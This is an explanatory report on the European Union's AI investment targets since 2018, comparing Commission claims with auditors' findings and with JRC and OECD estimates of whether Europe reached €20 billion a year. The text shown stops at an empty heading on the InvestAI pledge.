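# EU investment commitments for AI research: targets and actual amounts

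## What did the EU promise to invest in AI?

The European Union (EU) has announced three main figures for investment in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. Two cover spending from the EU's own budget, with €1.5 billion in total for 2018–2020 and at least €1 billion a year for 2021–2027. The third, €20 billion, covers combined investment by the EU, national governments and private companies, first as a total for 2018–2020 and later as a yearly amount. If the EU budget supplied €1 billion a year and combined investment reached €20 billion a year, the EU would be contributing 5% of the total.

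The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced all three figures. It proposes the EU budget and manages most of the research spending in it, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments decide the amounts. The Commission has even less say over the rest of the €20 billion. *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, notes that supporting AI is mainly the member states' job. The EU coordinates and supports their work. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and added €2 billion in 2020.

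Most of the EU money comes through three programmes. Horizon 2020 funded research from 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe replaced it for 2021–2027. The Digital Europe Programme, also for 2021–2027, pays for things that researchers and firms share, such as supercomputers, data spaces, an online library of AI algorithms and sites where companies can test AI products. The €1 billion a year comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe together, so not all of it is for research.

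### One project, four amounts

Official sums for AI differ partly because officials count at different stages and sometimes include private money. Take an invented project in which some universities and companies plan to spend €10 million on AI that inspects bridges. In 2021 the Commission publishes a call for proposals with a budget of €7 million. In 2022 it picks the bridge project and signs a legally binding grant of €6 million to cover 60% of the costs, leaving €1 million of the call budget unawarded. It then pays the grant in instalments, with €2 million in the first year and the rest by 2025, so a count of payments after the first year gives only €2 million. The companies have to find the remaining €4 million of the project's costs, and a press officer can add this to the grant and announce that the EU has mobilised €10 million.

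In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) explained that the 60% rate applies to a Horizon Europe pilot scheme for "innovation actions", projects relatively close to the market. Ordinary research projects, the usual form of AI funding, get 100%. Their partners need not add anything, so any private money that the EU "mobilises" must come from what companies spend alongside the project. Estimates of that spending vary widely. The Commission reported €3.50 of private co-investment for every euro from the European Innovation Council, its fund for risky new technology, but expected €100 million of start-up support under another programme, InvestEU, to bring in a further €1 billion.

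Whether the EU kept a promise can depend on when the money is counted. For 2021–2022, the Commission counted more than €3 billion in calls, while the auditors found that the EU had underspent by €600 million, as Science|Business reported in *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

### €1.5 billion for 2018–2020

The European Commission made the earliest promise on 25 April 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication (a policy paper without the force of law). It undertook to raise AI investment under Horizon 2020 to around €1.5 billion by the end of 2020, an average of €500 million a year, and described this as an increase of around 70%. The percentage only fits a comparison of yearly spending. Horizon 2020 had put around €1.1 billion into AI-related research in 2014–2017, or €275 million a year, so the yearly rate was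 to rise by roughly 80% and the total by little more than a third. Rounding probably explains the difference between 70% and 80%.

None of this enlarged the EU budget. The Commission stated in a footnote that it would finance the work from the existing budget, subject to later revisions of the Horizon 2020 work programme, so AI was to get a larger share of the same total. Science|Business reported the sum as research money in *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B* (2018). This is broadly right, but the Commission's list also included a platform for easy access to algorithms, advice centres for small firms and industrial data platforms.

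The Commission expected its €1.5 billion to trigger another €2.5 billion over the same period through existing public-private partnerships, such as those in robotics and big data, where companies invest alongside the EU. That €2.5 billion is mobilised investment, meaning a forecast of what others would spend, and no budget includes it.

### At least €1 billion a year for 2021–2027

In December 2018 the Commission published a second communication, the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and attached the plan itself as an annex of the same name. Representatives of the member states, Norway and Switzerland had helped to prepare the plan. The Commission repeated the €1.5 billion and said it had proposed that the EU invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe during the next seven-year budget. In the accompanying press release, *Member States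 and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), the Commission wrote "at least €7 billion" instead. Both figures give the same minimum over seven years, but the second would allow the EU to spend less than €1 billion in the early years and make up the difference later.

The Commission had only proposed the €1 billion a year. Parliament and the governments had not yet adopted the budget, and in a footnote to the annex the Commission made all EU amounts from 2020 onwards subject to the underlying laws, the work programmes and the yearly budgets. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) revised the plan in April 2021, after the new budget period had begun, but still described the €1 billion a year as "proposed". The auditors later summarised the same figure as a commitment by the Commission. That seems fair politically,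 but legally the figure was an intention, like the rest of the plan.

At least one set of planning figures fell well short of €7 billion. Slides by Gross, a Commission official, show an estimated €4.7 billion for AI in 2021–2027, with €2.6 billion from Horizon Europe and €2.1 billion from Digital Europe. In the 2021 revision, the Commission also pointed to the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's €672.5 billion pandemic recovery fund, a fifth of which was to go to digital projects. According to the auditors, the plans included no AI target for that fund.

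### The changing €20 billion

The wording of the €20 billion target has shifted more than that of the other two. In its April 2018 communication, the Commission estimated that public and private investment in AI research and development had come to €4–5 billion in 2017, and it wanted to increase "this investment" to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. The €20 billion was a three-year total. The Commission calculated that if governments and companies matched the EU's own effort, total investment would grow to around €7 billion a year, or a little over €20 billion in three years. The communication's wording is easy to misread as a target of €20 billion a year because the 2017 figure is a yearly amount.

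A Commission factsheet of December 2018, also titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, states the target most clearly, as €20 billion in total for 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year after that. Other texts state it differently, including the Commission's April 2018 press release, *Artificial intelligence*, and a May 2020 factsheet, *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that monitors the plan with the Commission, words it differently again in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

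| Document | Wording of the target | Taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, communication, April 2018 | At least €20 billion by the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade | About €7 billion a year for three years, then nearly three times as much |
| *Artificial intelligence*, press release, April 2018 | An increase "by at least €20 billion" between then and the end of 2020 | €20 billion on top of existing investment |
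| European Commission, annex, December 2018 | At least €20 billion in 2018–2020, rising progressively to €20 billion a year in the course of the next decade | The yearly sum may come late in the 2020s |
| European Commission, press release, December 2018 | At least €20 billion "from now until the end of 2020", then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade | Two years for the first €20 billion instead of three |
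| European Commission, factsheet, May 2020 | €20 billion a year by the end of 2020 | At least four times the 2017 level within three years |
| European Commission, revised plan, April 2021 | A gradual increase to €20 billion a year over the course of this decade | No fixed year |
| OECD, progress report | At least €20 billion a year by 2030 | Reaching it in 2030 is enough |

Investing more than €20 billion every year from 2021 to 2030 would total more than €200 billion, while a steady rise from €7 billion in 2020 to €20 billion in 2030 would total about €140 billion. Someone checking the figures halfway through the decade could therefore report failure against the April 2018 wording and good progress against the 2021 wording.

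The definition of investment also changed. The 2017 baseline covered research and development, while both 2018 press releases referred to research and innovation. The auditors interpreted the target as covering both AI research and AI adoption, so a bank's spending on installing AI software would count too. A wider definition makes the target easier to meet, and whether Europe has reached €20 billion a year depends heavily on which definition is used.

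In these papers, €7 billion can refer to three different amounts: yearly investment from all sources in 2018–2020, the yearly contribution of governments and the EU once the total has reached €20 billion, or the EU budget's contribution over the whole of 2021–2027.

### Where the figures came from

The Commission justified the targets mainly by comparing Europe with other regions. In both 2018 communications, it cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of private investment in AI in 2016: €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe. On those ranges, North America invested roughly four to eight times as much as Europe. This is a good reason to want more investment, but it does not show how much the EU should invest. The estimate covers private money in a single year, whereas the €20 billion target includes public money. The gap between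 the United States and the EU also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, according to estimates that the auditors cited.

The 2017 baseline of €4–5 billion was rougher. The Commission estimated it by assuming that AI made up about 13% of spending on research and development in information and communication technologies. It chose 13% because AI had taken roughly that share of its own research budget for these technologies since 2014, and it applied a similar share to governments and companies. For companies this gave about €4 billion, which the Commission called consistent with McKinsey's findings, although the top of McKinsey's range for Europe a year earlier was €3.2 billion. Raising the baseline by 70%, the increase the EU planned for its own spending, gives €6.8–8.5 billion a year. The €20 billion for 2018–2020 therefore looks like a guess about 2017 spending scaled up by that percentage.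 The figure of €20 billion a year has even less evidence to support it. The Commission remarked that it would imply about €7 billion a year of public money, "on par with other continents".

The auditors found no documented assessment to justify the targets or the expected public and private contributions, and the European Commission had not specified how to measure progress. One reason was that it had gathered no data on the state and needs of AI in each country when it drew up the 2018 plan. Its own guidelines call for impact assessments of major initiatives and for specific, measurable objectives. The Commission replied that it had taken national needs into account by developing the plan with the member states. That may be so, but consulting governments does not establish how to measure progress. The Commission only began developing a new monitoring framework, which covers public and private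 investment, in 2023.

Nobody divided the €20 billion target among the member states, and the plan left the form and content of national AI strategies to each government. Nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public AI spending, and the OECD counted 12 of 27 states with a dedicated budget for their AI strategy.

In the press release on its audit, the European Court of Auditors called the investment targets "too vague and outdated" because the Commission had not changed them since 2018. In the *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), national ministers in the Council of the European Union agreed that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for new ones, but warned that prescriptive national targets might distort investment. The sums discussed have since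 grown much larger. In November 2026, after the InvestAI pledge of 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said €500 billion was needed from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, as trend.at reported in *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Later that month, CNA published *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026).

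## Did the EU budget deliver the promised sums?

On the auditors' count, AI spending from the EU budget came within €100 million of the 2018–2020 target and then fell €600 million short in 2021–2022. The European Court of Auditors compared the targets with the value of the AI grants that the Commission had signed:

| Period | Target | Signed grants | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion | Horizon 2020 |
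| 2021–2022 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 billion | Horizon Europe €1.0 billion, Horizon 2020 €0.2 billion, Digital Europe €0.2 billion |

About €0.2 billion of the 2018–2020 money went to countries outside the EU, which leaves €1.2 billion for recipients in the member states.

The auditors had to calculate these totals themselves because the Commission had not systematically labelled AI projects under Horizon 2020. They took the grant records of all three programmes from the Commission's management systems, searched the project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", and added up the EU's contribution to every matching grant.

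The auditors blamed the shortfall mainly on the late start of Horizon Europe. The EU adopted the programme in April 2021, and the Commission published the first work programme, which lists the planned calls, in June. Applicants then had to write proposals and the Commission had to evaluate them, so it signed very few AI grants before the end of the year. Most of the €1.0 billion from Horizon Europe must therefore date from 2022, which suggests the EU was spending at roughly the promised rate by then. If so, the EU lost most of one year and had not made it up by the end of 2022, when the auditors' data end.

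### How the Commission arrived at €3 billion

The European Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in calls for 2021–2022, 50% more than the target. In the same reply, it also described this money as "allocated", which sounds more like grants than calls. The auditors counted €1.4 billion, including €0.2 billion left over from Horizon 2020. The other €1.2 billion came from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and is at least €1.8 billion less than the Commission's figure.

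Suppose that in autumn 2022 the Commission publishes a €30 million call for better cancer screening, and labels it as AI because applicants will probably use image-recognition software. The Commission's total for 2022 immediately rises by €30 million, but the auditors' total does not change, because the Commission will not sign any grants from this call until 2023. A later count of the same calls would include more grants, so this part of the difference shrinks with time.

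In 2023 the Commission signed three grants of €9 million each from a call budget of €30 million, leaving €3 million unspent. All three teams train image-recognition software, but only one project has "deep learning" in its title, so a keyword search for that term finds €9 million of the €27 million granted. Waiting longer will not close the gaps between the budget, the signed grants and the search result.

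The teams may also do different things with AI. One might develop a new way to train it, while another buys a finished product to study tumours. The Commission said its tagging covers the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so it probably includes both. It did not say how much of the grant it counts when only part of a project involves AI. If a team spends a fifth of its grant on AI and the Commission counts the whole grant, the amount recorded for that project is five times what the team spent on AI.

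The auditors' method therefore tends to undercount, although it can also overcount, since it counts the full budget of any project with "artificial intelligence" in its title, even if half the money goes to work other than AI. The Commission's method tends to overcount, but tags can also miss projects. When the auditors looked up ten completed AI projects in CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects, only five had an AI tag. CORDIS assigns its tags by algorithm, grant recipients can change them, and the Commission had done nothing to make them consistent with the newer tags in Horizon Europe.

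Signed grants seem the better test of whether the EU kept its promise, but a search of titles is too crude to measure the shortfall. The true figure for 2021–2022 is probably between €1.4 billion and €3 billion, a range that includes the €2 billion target.

Totals for AI research can be much higher when they include projects that only use AI as a tool. The European Research Council, which funds basic research from the EU budget, reported more than €2 billion for AI since 2007, according to Agence Europe's *ERC publishes analysis of its project portfolio from perspective of artificial intelligence*. That total covers 1,048 projects, including those that only use AI in their scientific work.

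In a 2023 study, Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, put EU funding for AI in 2014–2020 at €10 billion. The EU auditors' figures for the same period add up to €1.8 billion. Late signatures cannot explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from what each counted as AI funding. The Eticas total is also easy to confuse with the nearly €10 billion that the EU envisaged for AI in 2014–2027, which EUbusiness reported when the auditors began their work. That sum was a plan for a period twice as long, and it roughly matches the €2.5 billion planned under Horizon 2020 plus the €7 billion planned for 2021–2027.

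### Growth and private money under Horizon 2020

The Commission had promised to raise AI spending under Horizon 2020 by around 70%. Whether it did so depends on how much it spent in 2014–2017, the starting point for the increase. The Commission put that amount at €1.1 billion, while the auditors found only €0.4 billion.

| Spending in 2014–2017 | Spending in 2018–2020 | Change in the yearly average |
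|---|---|---|
| €1.1 billion (Commission) | €1.5 billion (target) | +82% |
| €1.1 billion (Commission) | €1.4 billion (auditors) | +70% |
| €0.4 billion (auditors) | €1.4 billion (auditors) | +367% |

The middle row matches the promise only by coincidence, because it mixes two ways of counting. The last row uses one method throughout, but a search of titles can miss projects named after a technique. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the digital policy think tank Open Future, point out that the technology sector used to describe such systems by method, such as "computer vision", and that the label "AI" has increasingly replaced these terms only since the early 2020s. The auditors may therefore have missed projects in both periods, and their growth rate is right only if they missed a similar share in each.

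Even so, the EU probably achieved the 70% increase. The auditors' figure of €1.4 billion is more likely to be too low than too high, and it is already enough for that increase on the Commission's baseline.

The Commission had less success in getting others to pay. The EU bore 74% of the cost of AI projects under Horizon 2020, compared with 78% for the programme as a whole. So for every €100 of EU money, project partners added about €35 to AI projects and €28 across the programme. The auditors called this a modest difference and found no sign that the plans had sped up private funding.

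The results were worse in the two public-private partnerships that the Commission had counted on in 2018. Companies helped to design the calls, yet the EU paid 91% of project costs in the robotics partnership and 85% in the big data partnership. The two industry associations reported that companies had invested €2.5 billion and €2.3 billion outside the projects, slightly above their targets, but the figures came from an anonymised survey and the auditors could not establish how reliable it was. For the successor partnership, which covers AI, data and robotics together, the Commission and industry set a private investment target of €1.3 billion, about a third of the earlier two targets combined. The Commission still expected the new partnership to attract private money at a similar rate.

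### Delays in Digital Europe

Digital Europe started even more slowly than Horizon Europe. By the end of June 2023, the Commission had published calls for proposals covering only 30% of the €2.1 billion for AI, partly because the EU had adopted the programme late. Much of the money was only loosely connected with AI. In the 2021–2022 work programme, the Commission set aside €437 million for data spaces, where organisations in the same field share data, compared with €110 million for AI testing facilities and €29 million for the online library of AI tools.

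The gap between plan and spending was widest for the testing facilities. Under the 2018 plan, the EU budget was to provide €1.5 billion for them. At the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €110.8 million, or 7% of that, to four facilities for farming and food, health, manufacturing and smart cities. It had published no calls for facilities in finance, transport, earth observation or security, which the programme's founding law also lists. The four facilities needed more than a year of building work, and the auditors expected the manufacturing facility, a five-year project, to be fully open for only three years.

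Other parts of the programme also ran late. Most of the first 136 digital innovation hubs, which advise small firms and public bodies, started work in January 2023, although the law required the network to be in place by April 2022. The Commission had to publish the call for the AI library twice. It never launched "Adopt AI", a scheme planned for 2021 to help public authorities use AI, and commissioned a study instead.

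The Commission replied that the hubs and testing facilities were fully operational as of March 2024 and that the library offered more than 193,510 items. The auditors might well have found more progress a year later. But the late opening does not explain why the EU had committed so little to testing, and the number of items in the library does not show that companies use them.

### Spending since 2023

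Only announcements and estimates are available for the years after the audit. In January 2024 the Commission presented a package for AI start-ups that it valued at close to €4 billion by 2027. The parts it listed add up to €3.8 billion. Of this, €1 billion is money the Commission hoped to attract through InvestEU, and €2.1 billion comes from the Commission and the member states together for supercomputers, chips and related services. The part most like the original promise is GenAI4EU, an estimated €500 million from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe for new uses of generative AI.

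The best recent figure for research comes from the European Commission's *EU invests €7.3 billion from Horizon Europe to enhance its competitiveness* (2025), which estimated that topics encouraging the development of AI would receive €1.6 billion in 2025, more than a fifth of that year's work programme. This figure is more useful than the earlier €3 billion because it excludes projects that merely choose to use AI methods. It is still an estimate of money on offer, and it covers only Horizon Europe.

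In October 2025 the Commission set a higher goal in its AI in Science Strategy, which aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly AI funding to over €3 billion and to provide researchers with €600 million in computing power (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). This implies a starting level of around €1.5 billion a year, which fits the estimate for 2025.

The calls since then are hard to add up because they mix AI with other subjects:

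- In January 2026 the Commission opened two Horizon Europe calls worth €307.3 million. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026), the larger one, at €221.8 million, also pays for quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds, and reserves over €40 million for open internet software.
- In April 2026 it offered €63.2 million from Digital Europe. The European Commission's *Commission makes €63.2 million available to support AI innovation* includes €8.5 million for tools that help companies to comply with EU rules and €6 million for research on the integrity of online information.
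- A notice from the European Commission of €1.3 billion from Digital Europe for 2025–2027 covers AI together with other digital fields.
- The €14 billion for Horizon Europe that the Commission announced in December 2025, and listed on its *Artificial intelligence* web page, is for research and innovation in general.

Neither the Commission nor the auditors appear to have published a running total since 2021. To be on schedule, the EU should have invested at least €6 billion by the end of 2026. By the Commission's way of counting, it has almost certainly done so, because €3 billion for 2021–2022 and €1.6 billion for 2025 already make €4.6 billion, leaving only €1.4 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2026 combined. By the auditors' stricter count, the EU had invested €1.4 billion by the end of 2022 and would have needed another €4.6 billion over four years, or €1.15 billion a year. That is plausible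 given the larger calls, but apparently unverified.

Counting spending on supercomputers could change the result. The EU buys them through EuroHPC, a joint body that combines EU, national and some private money. EuroHPC also runs 19 "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers suited to AI, and 13 smaller regional access points. Warso and Keseru put the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at up to €4.12 billion under rules amended in January 2026. The full amount would cover nearly 60% of the €7 billion promised for AI in 2021–2027.

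It is not clear whether spending on supercomputers should count. The auditors named supercomputers among the things that Digital Europe would fund under the AI plan, but the programme budgets €2.2 billion for them separately from the €2.1 billion for AI. A search for "machine learning" in grant titles is unlikely to find supercomputer purchases, and the €1.6 billion for 2025 refers to research topics, so both figures probably leave out most of this money. Scientists also use supercomputers for work unrelated to AI, such as climate models. Counting the AI Factories and leaving out the older machines would make sense, but the €4.12 billion covers both.

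### The €1 billion for Apply AI

In October 2025 the Commission also announced the Apply AI Strategy, with about €1 billion in funding, to get more companies and public services to use AI. The Commission was open that the money comes from existing programmes. Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out 1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025) cites the Commission as saying that the sources would include Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and that governments and companies might add matching funds. EERA, an alliance of energy research organisations, described the funding similarly.

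In Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026), Zuzanna Warso argues that the Commission habitually announces large sums made up of money it has already committed. She notes that the 2018 plan promised €1 billion a year from the same two programmes, and that eight years later the Commission presented the same amount as a new milestone.

The first sum was a yearly amount for AI of every kind, while the second is a single amount for putting AI to use. This difference hardly helps the Commission, since it makes the newer promise smaller. Warso also accepts that moving money within a fixed budget can matter, because it shows that the Commission now wants to spread AI through the economy as well as study it. But any money the Commission adds for adoption has to come from something else, possibly research.

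The European Commission does not seem to have answered this criticism directly. In its review of the first year of the AI Continent Action Plan, the wider programme that includes Apply AI, it listed €1 billion as "earmarked", or reserved in advance. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* gives the Commission's figure as "up to €1 billion" in dozens of calls. Neither description shows how much the Commission has awarded.

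Adding Apply AI to the other totals counts some money twice. For example, the €221.8 million call of January 2026 supports projects that advance the Apply AI strategy, so the same money could be included in the call's announced total, in the €1 billion for Apply AI and in the Commission's yearly estimate of AI funding under Horizon Europe.

### The rejected call for AI tagging

To prevent this kind of confusion, the auditors recommended that by the end of 2025 the Commission should tag all financial support for AI across the EU budget, using the same criteria, both when it plans the spending and when it carries it out. Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the think tank CEPS, told Science|Business that the EU's AI projects were too difficult to search for and that some databases were out of date.

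The Commission refused, pointing to an agreement between the EU institutions that names climate, biodiversity and gender equality as the priorities to track in the 2021–2027 budget. It argued that tracking these already takes a lot of work, and that the laws behind the programmes do not oblige anyone to supply data on AI. It also argued that new obligations would burden grant recipients, national governments and the bodies that manage the money.

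This objection is reasonable for some funds. National authorities choose the projects for the EU's regional funds, and the codes they use to classify those projects have no category for AI, so tagging would mean extra paperwork in 27 countries. The objection is much weaker for Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, because the Commission manages both itself. It already tags AI in Horizon Europe, which is how it could claim to have exceeded the target.

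In November 2024 the Council of the European Union largely sided with the Commission on tagging. The ministers cited the same agreement and wanted more effort to go into bringing research results to market instead of monitoring. They were more sympathetic to the auditors' request for measurable AI targets and indicators, which the Commission had also turned down. They asked the Commission to review whether it needed such indicators and to look for better ways to monitor projects under the next long-term budget.

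The EU's funding databases still had no common AI tag in June 2026, when Warso and Keseru compared them. Digital Europe, for example, has a budget line named "Artificial Intelligence", while the database of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, has no AI category, so users must search the project descriptions. They conclude that the headline figures are "effectively unverifiable". This is a fair description of totals that combine grants with loans, guarantees and regional funds, but slightly overstated for Horizon Europe, since anyone can download its project records and run a keyword search like the auditors'.

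## Has Europe reached €20 billion a year?

Europe has passed €20 billion a year, according to official estimates. The OECD and the Commission put AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, nearly 13 times the yearly target. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had estimated €12.7–16 billion for 2020. Most of the gap comes from how much ordinary spending on software, staff and equipment each study counts as AI, rather than from growth in AI spending.

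### The Joint Research Centre's estimates

Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the Joint Research Centre worked from national statistics. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, first collected what governments and companies spend on ten items in four groups:

- skills, meaning the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, plus corporate training
- research and development
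- data and equipment, meaning hardware, software, databases and telecommunications equipment
- intangible assets, meaning brands, design and "organisational capital", a firm's knowledge of how to run itself.

They then multiplied each total by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of the share that goes to AI. For software this was 1.31%, AI's share of all information and communication technology (ICT) patents worldwide. If a country spent €10 billion on software, they counted €131 million of it as AI investment.

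The range of items is wide because companies have to train staff and reorganise before AI is of much use to them. This makes sense for measuring adoption, but it goes well beyond the research and development in the Commission's 2017 baseline.

The estimates also changed between editions. Some figures below are calculated from the growth rates and percentages that the Joint Research Centre published.

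| Year | 2021 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €5.7–6.5 billion | €7.4–8.2 billion |
| 2019 | €7.9–9 billion | €10.6–12.5 billion |
| 2020 | – | €12.7–16 billion |

The 2022 edition raised the 2019 figure by more than a third, mostly because one coefficient changed. The 2021 edition, *AI Watch* (2021), put research and development at 10% of the total, or about €0.9 billion at the top of the range. The 2022 edition put it at about €3.9 billion for the same year. Evas and colleagues had started to average AI's share of patents with its share of scientific publications, arguing that many AI technologies cannot be patented. The correction seems fair, but it added almost as much to the 2019 total as a year of growth.

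The later figures add up to €31–37 billion for 2018–2020, far above the three-year target of €20 billion. The older edition gives about €14–15 billion for the first two years alone, which also suggests that Europe met the target. But counting only research and development, investment was €3.9 billion in 2019 and €4.8 billion in 2020. If it was no higher in 2018 than in 2019, the three-year total was below €13 billion, more than a third short of the target.

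In 2020, investment was 64–80% of the €20 billion yearly target. If it had kept growing by 20–28% a year, it would have passed the target between 2021 and 2023. The Joint Research Centre did not check whether this happened, because, as the European Court of Auditors noted, the Commission had asked it for data only for 2019–2021.

### The gap with the United States

The auditors concluded from the 2022 edition that the EU had exceeded its investment target and that its investment gap with the United States had more than doubled, to over €10 billion. The comparison leaves out the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, for which there were no comparable American data.

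| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €9.1 billion | €14.1 billion | €21.2 billion |
| EU | €4.8 billion | €7.8 billion | €10.7 billion |
| Gap | €4.3 billion | €6.3 billion | €10.5 billion |
| US investment as a multiple of the EU's | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The last row shows that the EU did not catch up but barely fell further behind in relative terms, which makes the auditors' finding look less dramatic. Investment more than doubled on both sides, so the gap in euros would have more than doubled even if both had grown at the same rate.

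Even these ratios are rough. For equipment, software and intangible assets, the Joint Research Centre used the same worldwide patent shares for every country. In those categories, the comparison mainly reflects higher overall spending in the United States, whether or not it involves AI.

### How the OECD reached €257 billion

The OECD published its estimate in September 2025 in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same two steps and ten items but newly calculated coefficients. Two of the seven authors worked at the Commission's AI Office, and the EU helped to pay for the study, so the Commission was involved in both measurements of progress towards its own target.

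In Germany, for example, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of scientific publications. Applying the average, 8.8%, to all German investment in research and development, about €123 billion, gives €10.8 billion for AI. Using patents alone would give about €3 billion, and using publications alone about €18.5 billion.

The method gives an EU total of €257 billion for 2023, with a range of €220–294 billion. Private investors account for 73% of this, or €188 billion. Skills make up 41%, data and equipment 37%, and research and development 13%. The table compares these amounts with the top of the Joint Research Centre's range for 2020.

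| Category | Joint Research Centre, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | €5.5 billion | €105.3 billion | 19 |
| Data and equipment | €4.6 billion | €95.4 billion | 21 |
| Research and development | €4.8 billion | €33.4 billion | 7 |
| Brands, design and organisational capital | €1.1 billion | €22.9 billion | 21 |
| Total | €16.0 billion | €257.0 billion | 16 |

The new coefficients explain most of the increase. For data and equipment, Fonteneau and colleagues replaced the worldwide figure of 1.31% with each country's own ratio of AI patents to ICT patents, which averages 27.9%. They also defined AI patents more broadly and used more recent ones. The average share of IT specialists who work on AI rose from about 1% to 15.6%. Neither study had a direct count of these specialists, so the Joint Research Centre relied on the number of AI graduates in 2015–2017 and the OECD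 on the number of university places on courses with AI content.

The OECD's growth rates imply that spending on research and development, data and equipment, organisational capital and training was about €77 billion in 2019 and €144 billion in 2023. The Joint Research Centre had estimated only €7.8 billion for 2019, even though it also included brands and design. The new method therefore raised the 2019 estimate about tenfold, while spending slightly less than doubled over the next four years.

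Some of that growth may not reflect extra spending either. If companies buy the same amount of software but inventors file more AI patents, the estimate of AI investment rises. In 2023, investment in two of the categories appeared to fall, largely because the share of AI patents fell.

### A target met before it existed

The OECD also estimated investment for earlier years, leaving out the pay of specialists and teachers because it had no older coefficients for them. In this series, data and equipment alone came to around €20 billion in 2015, three years before the Commission set the target. *What gets measured gets managed*, the OECD post that accompanied the study, nevertheless described the target as "largely met in 2023". By the OECD's own measure, Europe had already met it by 2015, so the measure cannot be used to judge whether the EU's plans worked.

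Research and development is a fairer test because the Commission's baseline covered it. The OECD's figure for 2023, €33.4 billion, is well above €20 billion, but its 2019 figure was already nearly €30 billion. The amount rose by 12.7% over those four years, before adjusting for inflation. The Commission had wanted investment to grow to at least four times its 2017 estimate of €4–5 billion. Europe has therefore passed the target amount but is far short of the growth the Commission sought.

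The United States still invests far more in AI than the EU. The OECD put US spending on AI research and development at €89.8 billion in 2023, 2.7 times the EU's. Including data and equipment, the US total was €314 billion and the EU's was €129 billion. These ratios are higher than the Joint Research Centre's, but the methods differ, so the increase does not show whether the gap widened after 2020.

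The OECD's amounts may also be too high. It attributed 26% of American AI research and development, about €23 billion, to the public sector. The European Court of Auditors, citing Stanford University, put all US public spending on AI in 2022 at $3.3 billion. The two figures cover different years and probably different kinds of spending, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

### How reliable is the estimate?

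Fonteneau and colleagues checked their result in two ways. First, they averaged the patent shares with other indicators, such as the share of AI specialists, to make the result less dependent on patents. This lowered the EU total by 6%, to €242 billion, but some countries' totals changed much more. France's fell from €44 billion to €37 billion, and Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion.

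The second check produced the range of €220–294 billion. It raised and lowered each coefficient by how much it varies between countries, but in a way that hardly affects small coefficients. The share of AI among all patents ranges from zero in some countries to 8.2% in Lithuania, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so the check moved the estimates that use this share by only about 2%. More importantly, differences between countries cannot show whether the coefficients are too high everywhere. The Joint Research Centre's 1.31% for software is far outside the range tested.

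Some of the national results are implausible. Lithuania had more AI patents than ICT patents, because the OECD defined the two groups separately, so its coefficient for software is 133%. Its estimated investment in AI software and databases is therefore €1.7 billion, more than the total of about €1.3 billion it invested in all software and databases. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated investment in AI software and equipment is zero, even though 57% of Romania's IT specialists supposedly work on AI. These countries are too small to change the EU total much, but the same method produced the figures for Germany and France.

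The pay of IT specialists is a bigger concern, since it makes up 39% of the total. National accounts usually count as investment only the part of a programmer's pay that goes into creating lasting software. Fonteneau and colleagues counted all the pay of AI specialists, arguing that AI is still immature, and counted software separately. If a bank pays a programmer to build an AI system for its own use, that salary may therefore be counted under both skills and software.

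They acknowledge many of these limits, calling the results "broad estimates" and noting that investment may not follow patents one for one. They filled gaps in the data, for example by using Austrian and Swedish ratios to estimate German public spending on hardware. They also left out energy and may have missed AI services that companies buy from abroad. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* calls the method "experimental" and lists planned updates for 2024 and 2025. The first national estimates under new international accounting rules, which treat AI as an asset for the first time, should follow by 2029–2030.

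For now, it is reasonable to believe that Europe invests more than €20 billion a year in AI if investment includes adoption, staff and equipment. Even the Joint Research Centre's much lower estimates were rising towards that amount. The evidence is too weak to tell whether investment in research and development alone exceeds €20 billion, because the two methods give such different amounts.

### The €200 billion InvestAI pledge

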